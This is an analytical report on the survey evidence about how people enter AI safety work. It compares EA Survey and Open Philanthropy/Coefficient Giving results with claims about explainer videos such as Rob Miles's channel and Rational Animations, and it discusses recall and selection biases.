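# How people enter AI safety careers: survey evidence on explainer videos and question-and-answer sites

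## What explainer media are and what "entry point" can mean

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers try to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understand how they work internally, and test them for dangerous abilities. People in policy draft rules and standards, advise governments and campaign. Many people in the field took up the work because they think AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control and cause human extinction. But most experts at universities and companies find no scientific basis for predicting that AI will soon endanger the whole species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

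The field is small, with the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These rough estimates are based largely on organisations' websites. They leave out academics who work on the same problems under another label, and they include some staff of broad research institutes who work on other questions. They probably leave out more people than they wrongly include, so the true figure is likely higher.

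Some people in AI safety trace their interest to a YouTube video they saw as teenagers or students, and funders have paid for more videos partly in the hope of bringing more people into the field this way. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what else attracted the people who credit a video, and on what it means to call one thing their entry point.

### Routes into the field

No standard degree leads to a job in AI safety, and most people pass through several informal stages, the oldest of which is reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. LessWrong is still active, as is the AI Alignment Forum, where approved researchers post. According to the directory *Media channels* (2026), LessWrong carries copies of the Alignment Forum's posts so that anyone can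 comment on them.

University groups came later. Students run them, usually as weekly reading groups with occasional talks. Online courses cover similar reading with a discussion leader. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours helps people choose what to do next and also runs a video channel, AI in Context. Fellowships give newcomers a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, about 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026, around twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier, so finishing a fellowship does not guarantee a job.

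Online video overlaps with all of these. Organisers in Cambridge asked Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, to speak at the launch of a series of AI safety meetups. The announcement, talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI*, introduced him as someone people would know from YouTube. Anyone who came because of the videos and stayed for the meetups could later name either one as their entry point. Miles also directs newcomers to other resources. In *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, a summary of a podcast conversation, his recommendations include the AI Safety Fundamentals course, an organisation that supports people who want an AI safety career, and a list of courses and conferences.

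### The explainers and their audiences

Explainer media are videos and question-and-answer sites that explain AI risk to people outside the field. Both formats suit a subject on which newcomers keep raising the same objections. In the 2023 blog post *Robert Miles Makes Accessible AI Safety Videos*, Johnson recalls telling a small group of students about the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips harms everyone in pursuing it. The students asked whether it would be like *Terminator*, why the machine wouldn't notice that its goal was stupid, and why nobody could just turn it off. Johnson had no time to answer every question and now recommends Miles's introductory video. AISafety.info, a site that Miles founded, offers written answers to such questions. Johnson's students heard about AI risk from a person in a classroom, and anyone introduced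 to it that way would see a video only afterwards.

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. He began in the mid-2010s as a guest on Computerphile, a general computing channel, and opened his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, in 2017. His channel covers technical ideas such as instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It had 145,000 subscribers in November 2023, when Pour interviewed him for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*. Computerphile is far larger. It had 2.53 million subscribers in May 2025, according to vidIQ's *Computerphile YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and has since grown to nearly 2.6 million. Only some of its videos concern AI risk, but a viewer who remembers "a Rob Miles video" may well have seen it on Computerphile.

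Rational Animations makes animated films, many of them adapted from essays and parables. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini started it in February 2021. That May, Ascani, who posts as Writer, announced it as a channel about rationality (how to reason better) and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. AI safety became a main focus later. The channel had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit*, Ascani's appeal for new board members, gives figures of 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. By 17 August 2026 the figures were 470,000 and 34.2 million, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*.

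Those totals overstate the audience for AI safety. The YouTube account dates from 2011, and its most popular upload is an old clip of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. The clip's 5.5 million views are about one-sixth of the channel's total. Writer acknowledged in 2021 that most of the channel's audience was then arriving through the old clips. Subscriber counts can also overstate the audience for AI safety, since a person can subscribe for one kind of video and ignore the rest.

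*What's going on in video in AI safety these days* covers other channels, including Siliconversations, Digital Engine and Drew Spartz's Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. *Media channels* still calls Miles's channel the most popular in AI safety education, but this is probably right only if "education" is defined narrowly, because Species and Rational Animations each have more than twice as many subscribers as Miles's channel had in late 2023.

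What counts as success for the videos depends partly on who funds them and why. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $285,000 to Rational Animations as part of its support for outreach aimed at "growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". It later recommended €2.74 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations video animation costs* lists that grant under capacity-building, the foundation's term for bringing people into a field and training them. So at least one large funder has treated animation as a recruitment tool, which is evidence of what it expected but not of whether the videos recruited anyone.

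Other backers use video to reach the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes ControlAI, a British nonprofit that pays established YouTubers to cover AI safety. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Its founder talks about a gap in public awareness, and such a campaign could succeed without adding a single researcher to the field. The newspaper presents social video as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. That seems fair for mass campaigning but not for video in general, since an EA fund gave Rational Animations its first grant in April 2021.

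### Three questions that people run together

Pour says that Miles has educated thousands of people, "including many now working on advocacy, policy, and technical research". If true, this could mean that those people first heard of AI risk from Miles, that they remember the videos as important, or that they would be doing something else now without the videos. These are separate claims, so each needs its own name.

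*First exposure* is the source from which a person first heard of AI risk, or of the community a survey asks about. An *important influence* is a source that a person says mattered to their involvement or career, whether or not it came first. *Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the source.

Ines, an invented example, is 16 when she watches a Computerphile video about why a robot might resist its own off switch. She enjoys it, watches two more, and then barely thinks about the subject for three years. At 19 she joins her university's AI safety group because a friend runs it. She reads the papers, argues about them every week and gradually comes to think the problem is serious. At 22 she turns down a job at a software company for a place on a fellowship, and at 25 she is still doing AI safety research.

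Ines first heard of AI risk from the video, but she would say that what mattered most was the group, where she changed her mind and made her friends. We can judge which step changed her path by imagining what would have happened without each one. Without the video, her friend would still have invited her to the group. Without the group, she would have taken an online course that the same friend kept recommending, and still applied for the fellowship. Without the fellowship, she would have taken the software job and stayed there. If this is right, the fellowship changed her path, but the video and the group did not.

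Suppose instead that Ines was busy at 19 and said yes to her friend only because she recognised the topic from the videos. The videos would then have counterfactual influence too, perhaps a great deal of it. But she would still tell an interviewer that she heard of AI risk from the videos and that the group was what mattered. Her answers to the two easier questions would be the same in both cases, so the interviewer couldn't use them to tell which case is true.

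Counterfactual influence also doesn't divide into shares that add up to a whole. If Ines needed the video, the group and the fellowship, each made the whole difference, and three organisations could each truthfully claim credit for her career. If every step had a ready substitute, none of them could. A video can also have an intermediate effect, such as bringing somebody into the field two years earlier than they would have come otherwise, or leading them into technical research when they would have gone into policy.

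The other two questions also have problems. Answers about first exposure depend on memory, often of something trivial that happened a decade ago, and on what the person is asked to remember. Ines first heard of AI risk from a video, but she may have first heard of effective altruism (EA) from the university group, in which case a survey about EA would record a different first exposure. Important influences are easier to report, since people have some authority over what mattered to them. But they will probably recall two years of weekly meetings more readily than a ten-minute video, regardless of how much each influenced them.

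Some people try to answer the counterfactual question about themselves. One reader who replied to Writer's announcement had come to EA through the rationality community and thought it plausible that they would never have got involved without it. That guess is reasonable, but the reader has no way to check it.

Several people can also share credit for someone's entry into the field. According to Pour, Yudkowsky's writings first convinced Miles, the field's best-known video explainer, to take AI safety seriously. A researcher who came in through Miles's videos was therefore indirectly influenced by essays they may never have read. People may also leave a video out entirely when they recall how they entered the field. In 2021 Writer promised not to advertise LessWrong or the EA Forum aggressively to viewers, for fear that a rush of newcomers would spoil the forums. Viewers who ended up there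 would often have needed some further prompt, and they may remember that prompt instead of the video.

### Selection on the outcome

Most of the evidence about entry points comes from people already in the field, because they are easy to find and willing to answer. Surveying only people who entered the field leaves out those who saw the same material and did not enter. Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome.

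The share of AI safety researchers who saw a certain video differs from the share of its viewers who become AI safety researchers. With tens of millions of views and a field of perhaps one or two thousand people, the second share is almost certainly tiny, even if the first is large. Similarly, nearly all professional footballers had a ball as children, but few children with a ball become professionals. A survey of professionals would establish only the first of these facts.

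Knowing both shares would still not show what effect the video had. Computerphile attracts people who like computing, and technical AI safety recruits from the same people, so many researchers would probably have watched it even if it had never changed anyone's mind. Measuring the effect would require comparing viewers with otherwise similar people who hadn't watched, and following both groups long enough to see what jobs they took, which for someone like Ines means nine years.

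Surveys can also understate a video's effect. If only a few hundred people saw a video, few researchers will mention it, though it may have influenced a large share of its viewers. Surveys of the field also miss people whom a video put off, and people who took its argument seriously but acted on it in another role, such as a civil servant, a donor or an engineer at an ordinary software company. ControlAI is trying to reach the general public, so its sponsored videos could work well and still barely show up in a survey of AI safety researchers.

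## Rethink Priorities' surveys of the effective altruism community, 2018 to 2024

Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism (EA), and the EA community has a survey that goes back to 2014. The nonprofit Rethink Charity ran the first one, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it now, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a topic page on the EA Forum. The survey was close to annual until 2020 and has since appeared every two years. For a decade it has included much the same questions about how respondents found EA, so it is useful for spotting trends. But the answers describe how people found EA, not AI safety, and a person can find EA through an article on malaria nets without thinking about AI.

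### Who takes part and what they answer

The survey is open to anyone who broadly identifies with EA or has any involvement with the community. The 2024 version took about ten minutes and offered a chance to win $1,000 to give to charity. There is no list of effective altruists to sample from at random, so Rethink Priorities relies mainly on EA organisations to publish links and on respondents to pass them on. In 2022, 29% of respondents came from the EA Forum, 21% from 80,000 Hours and 12% through other respondents. Only 27 people came from LessWrong. In 2024, 29.4% came from direct emails, 18.5% from 80,000 Hours, and 14.6% from Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog by Scott Alexander.

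The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, down from over 3,500 in 2022. More than two-thirds were men. The median age was 31, and the median age at which people first got involved was 24, so many were recalling events from five or ten years earlier.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* included two questions about how people entered EA. One was "How did you first hear about Effective Altruism?", and respondents could pick only one answer. For the other, they ticked every factor that had been important in "getting you into" EA or in changing what they did as a result. Later versions of the second question have simpler wording about what was important for getting involved. Respondents don't say whether they would have found EA anyway, so the surveys don't measure any source's counterfactual influence.

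### Where people first heard of EA

Personal contact has been the most common named source in every wave since 2018, while the share for 80,000 Hours has roughly doubled.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,593 | 2,137 | 1,912 | over 3,500 | 2,078 |
| First heard: personal contact | 16% | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| First heard: 80,000 Hours | 8% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
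| First heard: book, article or blog post | – | about 11% | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Important: 80,000 Hours | – | about 47% | about 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Important: personal contact | – | about 34% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 45% |

The response counts for 2018 to 2020 cover only people who answered the first-heard question, while those for the two later surveys cover the whole sample. The answer options also changed over the years. Moss writes in *EA Survey 2019* that podcasts became an option that year because so many people had written them in the year before. Podcasts made up 5.6% of answers in 2019, more than articles and blog posts.

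How people heard of EA also varies with the year they joined. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that among those who got involved in 2020, 17.1% had heard of EA from a personal contact, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from a podcast. Podcasts have since become less common among newer arrivals, and 80,000 Hours accounts for 24.6% of the newest group in the 2024 data. LessWrong, probably the source on the list with the closest ties to AI safety, fell from 39.1% of all respondents in 2014 to single digits. Some of these differences may come from people leaving. If most of those who arrived through podcasts in 2016 have left, podcasts will look less important for that year than they were.

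In 2024 Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 written answers and judged whether EA outreach had played a part in each person's first contact with EA. It found that 31.2% involved active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a podcast appearance by a prominent member of the community. Another 24% involved passive outreach, where someone came across EA material that no one was promoting to them, for instance by searching for "effective careers". The remaining 44.8% involved neither, and typically came through a friend or an ordinary news article. Rethink Priorities warns that the boundaries between these categories are unclear and that many answers gave little detail.

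An explainer video could fall under any of these headings. A paid plug for 80,000 Hours in a YouTube video would count as active outreach. Stumbling on a Rational Animations film would probably count as passive outreach, and hearing about EA in a general science video made by an outsider would count as neither. So we can't infer from the 31.2% how many people came through video, although it does show that deliberate promotion reaches a fair number of people who then stay.

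### What got them involved

In 2024, 59.2% of respondents ticked 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, 45% ticked personal contact with people in EA, 34.2% the charity evaluator GiveWell and 30.6% an EA group. Respondents who ticked at least one factor ticked 3.7 on average. The 59.2% therefore measures how many people 80,000 Hours helped, most of whom also credited something else.

Sources that introduce few people to EA can still influence many later. In the 2019 survey, only 2.5% of people had first heard of EA from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, yet 25.2% called it an important influence. For EA Global, a series of conferences, the figures were 0.2% and around 10%. Explainer videos might show the opposite pattern, with many first exposures and few mentions as an important influence. We can't check this because the write-ups discuss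 podcasts, books and blogs in connection with this question, but not video.

In a 2024 question more closely related to careers, respondents picked the factors that had most increased their ability to have a positive impact in the past 12 months. The most common choices were personal contact (42.3%), 80,000 Hours (34.1%) and EA conferences (22.9%). Among highly engaged respondents (those who had at least attended a conference, applied for career coaching or done something comparable), 60.9% picked personal contact. Podcasts received only 2.3% of all choices. But the 12-month limit excludes the influence people usually claim for videos, where someone watches one at school and takes up the work years later.

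### Where video can hide

Few respondents mentioned video directly. In 2019, 183 of the 2,137 people who answered the first-heard question chose "other", and ten of them wrote in YouTube (about 0.5% of the total). In 2020, 17 of 1,912 responses were YouTube write-ins (0.9%). Nine of these named the French channels Mr. Phi and Science4All, and two named a Polish channel, Everyday Hero. That leaves at most about six people who could have meant Computerphile or Robert Miles, and Rational Animations had not yet started.

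By 2024 the results had a category for videos other than TED talks. It included 2% of men, 0.4% of women and 5.6% of people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way. Weighting these figures by the gender split of the sample gives about 1.8% overall, or thirty-odd people. That is two to four times the share from write-ins in the earlier surveys. Some of the growth may be real, but people are also more likely to report something when it has its own category, as happened with podcasts.

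Those counts are too low, because many people who first met EA on a screen will have had another box to tick.

TED talks had their own category in 2019 and accounted for 4.6% of answers, about ten times as many as YouTube. Of the 76 people who gave details, 78% mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, whose talk is about giving to charity. Other answers that refer to Singer may also involve video. In 2018, about 30% of the written answers under "other" referred to him, often only by name, which could mean a book, a lecture or the TED talk. People who chose "educational course" sometimes meant his free online course, and such courses consist largely of recorded lectures.

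Podcasts are harder to judge because many are also on YouTube, and someone who watched an interview there might call it a podcast. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, did not originally list the podcasts people named, but they worked out the figures when a reader asked. Sam Harris's interview show, *Making Sense*, accounted for 62.6% of podcast mentions. In 2024 it accounted for 50.7%, followed by *The Tim Ferriss Show* with 8.8%, *Rationally Speaking* with 7.4% and *The Ezra Klein Show* with 5.1%.

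These are general interview programmes, not explainers of AI risk. Harris has talked about AI at length, but a member of staff at Giving What We Can attributed much of the 2020 jump in people recruited through podcasts to an episode in which Harris signed his company up to a giving pledge. If so, most of the video counted under "podcast" was probably about charity. It would then be evidence that video brings people into EA, but would be little evidence about videos that explain AI risk.

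The answer "80,000 Hours" covers a website, a podcast, a job board and career advice, and anyone who reached them from a video could name only the organisation. 80,000 Hours pays YouTube creators to advertise it, and it collects its own data on how users found it. In the EA Survey, people most often said they had found the site by searching online for something like "ethical careers". Sleegers and Moss found that this was the largest group in 2022 and that far fewer people mentioned advertisements. They add that some of the encounters through a search, social media or a video may also have been due to advertising. Of the 92 people who gave details in 2019, 23% described a search of their own and 17% a personal contact, usually somebody who had sent them a link.

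People will often credit the friend who sent them a video rather than the channel that made it, because the friend is easier to remember. More generally, people who arrive by several steps have to decide which one counts. An organiser from EA Estonia, where most members come through an introductory course, could not tell which answer members would choose. They might have seen the course on Facebook, joined it on a friend's advice, and read 80,000 Hours as part of it, all through a local group.

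Assuming that everybody who ticked "podcast" in 2019 had watched it on YouTube gives a rough upper limit on video's share. Adding them to the TED talks and the YouTube write-ins gives about 11%, compared with 14% for personal contact. The same calculation for 2024 also gives about 11%, compared with 17.9% for personal contact. Video would match personal contact only if most of the people who reached 80,000 Hours other than by passive discovery had also come from a video, which seems very unlikely given how many of them mention friends. Video is probably a bigger source of first exposure to EA than the write-ins suggest, perhaps several times bigger, but it would be surprising if it were the main one.

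### Who is missing

The upper limit is based on the assumption that people who came through video were as likely to take the survey as anyone else, which there are reasons to doubt.

After years of decline, the share of respondents who first heard of EA from the blog Astral Codex Ten rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but nearly all of the increase may reflect who saw the survey. The blog was a major source of respondents in 2024, and when Rethink Priorities left out everyone who had followed the blog's link, the figure dropped to 4.6%. Leaving out people who came from 80,000 Hours has a milder effect, lowering that organisation's share of first exposures from 15.8% to 11.5% and the share who call it important from 59.2% to 53.2%. Both adjustments go too far, because the people most influenced by a source are also the most likely to hear about a survey from it. The true figures probably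 lie between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

None of the referrers named in the 2022 breakdown was a video channel. Someone who discovered EA on YouTube and then read the EA Forum could have seen the survey there, but someone who kept watching videos and never joined anything would probably have missed it. Correcting for how respondents were recruited would therefore lower the figures for 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten and raise the figure for video, though nobody knows by how much video's would rise.

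Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a chapter written around the 2020 survey, gives little reason to expect that such problems can be fixed. Pollsters normally correct a skewed sample by comparing it with a census or an election result, but EA has no equivalent. Estimates of the number of active members ranged from about 4,700 to 13,000. Informal polls and comparisons with other counts suggested that around 40% of EA Forum members and 43% of local group members took part, but these members are easy to reach. The makeup of respondents also differed greatly depending on how they found the survey. Men made up 59% of those who used a link shared by another respondent and 83% of those who had agreed to an email after the previous survey.

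Rethink Priorities is fairly confident that people deeply involved in EA are more likely to respond to its surveys. This bias may not matter much for a question about careers, since nearly everyone who changes jobs because of EA is deeply involved. But it does affect the ranking of sources. In 2024, highly engaged respondents were more likely than the others to have first heard of EA from a personal contact (19.9% against 15.6%) or a TED talk (3.3% against 1.8%), and less likely to have first heard of it from 80,000 Hours (13.9% against 18.2%).

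Respondents recruited by TED talks may seem unusually committed because they have been in EA longer, rather than because the talks attract more committed people. Sleegers and Moss found that these respondents had been in EA for 4.8 years on average, compared with 2.6 years for those recruited by podcasts. People who have been around longer have had more time to become involved, and the half-hearted among them have had more time to leave.

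Comparisons between waves need similar care. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents who could have been matched to later answers were not matched to a 2024 response. Some had probably left EA, others had probably changed the email address they used, and many probably didn't make time for a survey in December. With that much turnover, a shift of two or three percentage points between surveys could easily come from a change in who answered.

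### What the series can tell us about AI safety

The survey has no question about where people first heard of AI risk. None of the five write-ups on how people get involved gives separate results for respondents who work on AI safety or consider it the top priority. The later write-ups compare men with women, white with non-white respondents, and highly engaged people with less engaged ones. So there is no published figure for the share of AI safety workers in the sample who got involved through video or any other route.

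The closest evidence is a regression in the cause priorities instalment of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. It estimated how strongly each factor was associated with giving a higher priority to reducing risks from AI, holding the other factors constant. Respondents who had got into EA via 80,000 Hours had about 1.9 times the odds of giving it a higher priority (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.4). LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds. Rethink Priorities highlighted only the largest associations, none of which involved video.

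80,000 Hours has long recommended work on AI risk, so this association may exist because it attracts people who were already interested, not because it persuaded anyone to care about AI. The models also explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people rated each cause, and Rethink Priorities thought they probably overstated the associations. People can also think AI should be a priority without working on it. In 2024, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, but only 18.5% gave research of any kind as their main career strategy.

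Another difficulty is that many people come to EA first and to AI later. In 2019, 42% of those who answered had changed their main cause since joining, most often away from global poverty. Among people who put the long-term future first, a group that includes many of those worried about AI, about 60% had previously prioritised something else. For them, the question about where they first heard of EA shows what led them to EA, perhaps a Peter Singer book, but not what later turned their attention to AI.

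Others do the opposite, like the hypothetical Ines, who would name her university group here rather than the Computerphile videos. The data could include many people like her or hardly any.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report on a supplementary survey of about 600 people that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. Respondents considered whether they would still have got involved if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of the respondents, 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 31.5% thought it more likely that they wouldn't. Most also said that the general ideas behind EA had mattered more to them than any specific cause.

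These answers are guesses about a change in what EA worked on, not in how people heard about it. Still, nearly a third of respondents believed that the particular cause had been decisive, so material about AI risk may draw in people who would not have come for EA's general ideas. Nobody has asked respondents the equivalent question about a video.

Rethink Priorities could fix much of this without collecting new data. It holds each person's answers on sources, causes and careers, and it offers to run extra analyses on request, so it could presumably tabulate how people who rate AI risk as the top priority first heard of EA. Perhaps only a dozen of them would have chosen video in 2024, and the table would still cover only their first exposure to EA. Coefficient Giving took a more direct approach and invited selected people already working on catastrophic risks to answer its own survey.

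The 2024 survey is the latest with published results. Rethink Priorities had planned a smaller interim survey for 2025 and the next full one for 2026. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the 2024 findings on causes for Rethink Priorities' newsletter, prompted a reader to ask why there hadn't been a 2025 survey. The gap matters because 80,000 Hours decided in early 2025 to concentrate on AI. People it has introduced to EA since then may well have heard about EA and AI risk at about the same time, but nearly all the 2024 respondents had come to EA before the change.

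## Coefficient Giving's surveys of people working on catastrophic risks, 2020 and 2023

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about how they had come to work on catastrophic risks, to learn whether its field-building grants had changed anyone's career. It chose whom to ask, whereas anyone with a link can take the EA Survey. Both surveys are more relevant than the EA Survey to how people enter AI safety, since many of the respondents worked on AI risk or planned to. But they also covered people working on pandemics and other threats, and the published results don't separate the AI safety workers from the rest.

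### Who answered in 2020

Open Philanthropy first asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and EA community-building whom to invite. It wanted people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Open Philanthropy also preferred people whom the advisers had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Its staff made the final choice, mostly picking people who knew EA ideas or someone in the community well enough not to find the questions odd.

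About 90% of the people invited responded (217 of 242). Each received $200, to keep or give to charity, for answering questions that probably took around three hours. Non-response therefore can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have distorted them a lot. The advisers probably wouldn't have known of someone who had learned about AI risk from YouTube and was working on it in a city with no EA group. Some advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

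Respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) were unusually academic. About 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of fifteen leading universities. For undergraduate degrees alone, the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. They were also much more engaged with EA than EA Survey respondents. Rose sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do, with separate categories for technical AI research and AI policy. However, about 15% had a clear interest in more than one area, and many hadn't settled on an area.

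The median respondent first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Miles opened his own channel in 2017 and Rational Animations started in 2021, so the only explainer videos that could have introduced most respondents to these ideas were Computerphile's early interviews with Miles. The 2020 survey was therefore very unlikely to find many people who first encountered the ideas through such videos, regardless of how many people the videos brought in later.

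Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. One adviser scored all 217 respondents from their backgrounds and career plans, other advisers gave their own scores where they disagreed, and the foundation averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far higher. Newer people tended to get low weights because the advisers knew less about them, so a route that mainly brought in recent arrivals would have counted for less. This may not have mattered much, as the main results hardly changed when the foundation left out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of the sample.

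### Four ways to measure influence

For the first measure, Open Philanthropy asked an open question about what had increased respondents' expected positive impact since their early teens, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability and background. Respondents then chose the four factors that had mattered most. This is closer to a question about counterfactual influence than anything in the EA Survey, because it asks people to compare themselves with similar peers. But respondents still had to guess what had made the difference.

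The 217 respondents gave 867 answers, roughly four each. About 38% of the answers named a specific person or one of 34 organisations, written works and forums that the foundation had picked in advance. The rest included medical school, a supportive family and an altruistic mindset. A source's score was its share of all 867 answers, so even successful sources scored very low. An organisation named by 16 respondents would score 1.8%. Fewer than 16 respondents were enough for third place in the unweighted ranking, so two or three people could have changed the order.

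The second measure counted everyone who mentioned a source anywhere in their open answers, whether or not it was among their final four. This captures smaller influences and depends less on a few individuals, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a life-changing influence.

For the third, respondents rated each of the 34 listed influences. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent ratings for "hindered" were worth -1, -3 and -10. Respondents could use each of the two strongest ratings up to three times. If they gave an influence more than one rating, the foundation took the average. For example, someone who said that a forum had slightly hindered them (-1) and also helped them (+3) gave it (-1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. If that person had a weight of 40, the forum got 40 weighted points. The foundation then divided each influence's total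 by the total for all influences.

On this scale, ten people who were slightly helped count for as much as one who was helped a lot. A video channel that slightly helped many respondents could therefore score well even if it helped few of them a lot, provided it was on the list. Hardly anyone reported harm, and negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. However, anyone whom a source had put off the field entirely was unlikely to be in the sample.

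Finally, respondents chose from the list the three influences that had helped them most. They could write in others, but write-ins made up only 6% of the answers.

The measures often gave different rankings. Local EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on both measures based on open questions, but fourth and seventh on the two based on the list. Open Philanthropy came 13th and 15th on the open-question measures, and first or second on the list-based ones. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, and the foundation could see who wrote each response. Staff read 50 responses closely and found that about a fifth of these respondents had named an organisation, work or forum as a top factor, but then picked a different one instead when choosing from the list.

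One explanation is that people shown a list of names rate how much they like each one, which is easier than working out how much it helped them. A list can also remind people of things they had forgotten. This may be important for video, because someone who watched a dozen videos at 16 may not think of them at 26 unless they see the channel's name.

### Looking for video in the 2020 results

The foundation names no video channels among the influences it discusses. It published only the top ten for each measure, to avoid damaging the reputations of those with low scores, so a channel could have ranked lower. But the full list consisted of organisations, discussion venues, and books, blogs and similar works, and the individuals the foundation highlights for their work, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Peter Singer, are all writers.

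If no channel was on the list, the two list-based measures could have counted video only through write-ins. The open questions would have been little better, because an answer giving "Computerphile" as a top factor would have been among the 62% that the foundation did not sort in detail. About 11% of all answers, or roughly 95, were clearly connected with EA or related ideas but named no specific person or listed influence.

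The foundation checked for important sources missing from its list and found none connected with EA that many respondents had named. The closest was *Wait But Why*, a blog with long illustrated posts on subjects including superintelligence, which had been important to only a few people. The check would probably have found a video channel that had mattered to twenty respondents, but might well have missed one that had mattered to three.

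Depending on the measure, respondents attributed about 60–70% of the reported impact to organisations, 20–30% to books, blogs and other works, and 10–20% to groups and forums. So people in this sample were quite willing to credit material they had come across alone, in print or on a screen.

Open Philanthropy also asked how respondents had first learned about EA or related ideas. These included the rationality community and Bostrom's work on existential risk, so respondents could report having come across AI risk before EA. About a quarter had first heard from a personal contact. Other people played some part in 36% of cases, but the foundation didn't always count them as the source. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel, and the respondent loved it, the novel counted as the source. By the same rule, a video sent by a friend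 would count as a video. Even so, the only video mentioned in the foundation's discussion of the answers is Singer's TED talk, and podcasts accounted for only about 2%.

One result supports reaching people younger, which video might do. Respondents' median answer for the best age to hear about these ideas was 16, four years below the median age at which they actually had. Many wished they had known before deciding what to study at university, and only five would have preferred to hear later. People who are happy with where they ended up may overestimate how receptive they would have been at 16, but the foundation still saw the answers as supporting outreach in high schools.

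The results for local groups suggest what kind of people were in the sample. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a group, according to Rose, and quite a few had founded or run the group they credited. University groups received 64% of the impact points that went to groups, or 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% after weighting. All four universities had much older groups than some other top universities did, and these groups may simply be very good. But if the advisers' contacts were concentrated at the same universities, the advisers would also have been more likely to recommend people from those groups. A viewer in a town with no group would have had neither a good group to learn from nor this better chance of being recommended.

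### The 2023 survey

The 329 respondents to the second survey included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Bergal (2026) published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues that more people should go into field-building. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

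As in 2020, respondents listed their top four influences without seeing any options, though this time the question was about what had mattered most to their current career path. Some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective. These are some of the results:

| Top-four influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
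| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 6 | 2% |
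| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |
| *Cold Takes*, a blog | 5 | 2% |

The six writers and *Cold Takes* received 106 mentions in total. If no respondent named more than one of them, 32% of respondents mentioned one, a higher share than for university groups. No video channel appears in the published table.

60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people considering field-building work, cites this as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field and treats it as evidence that field-building works. This is slightly too strong, because the sample included people who worked on other risks or who were likely to enter the field but had not yet done so, and not all respondents said they would have done something else without the programme. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the figure,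 since it receives money from Coefficient Giving and came second in the table.

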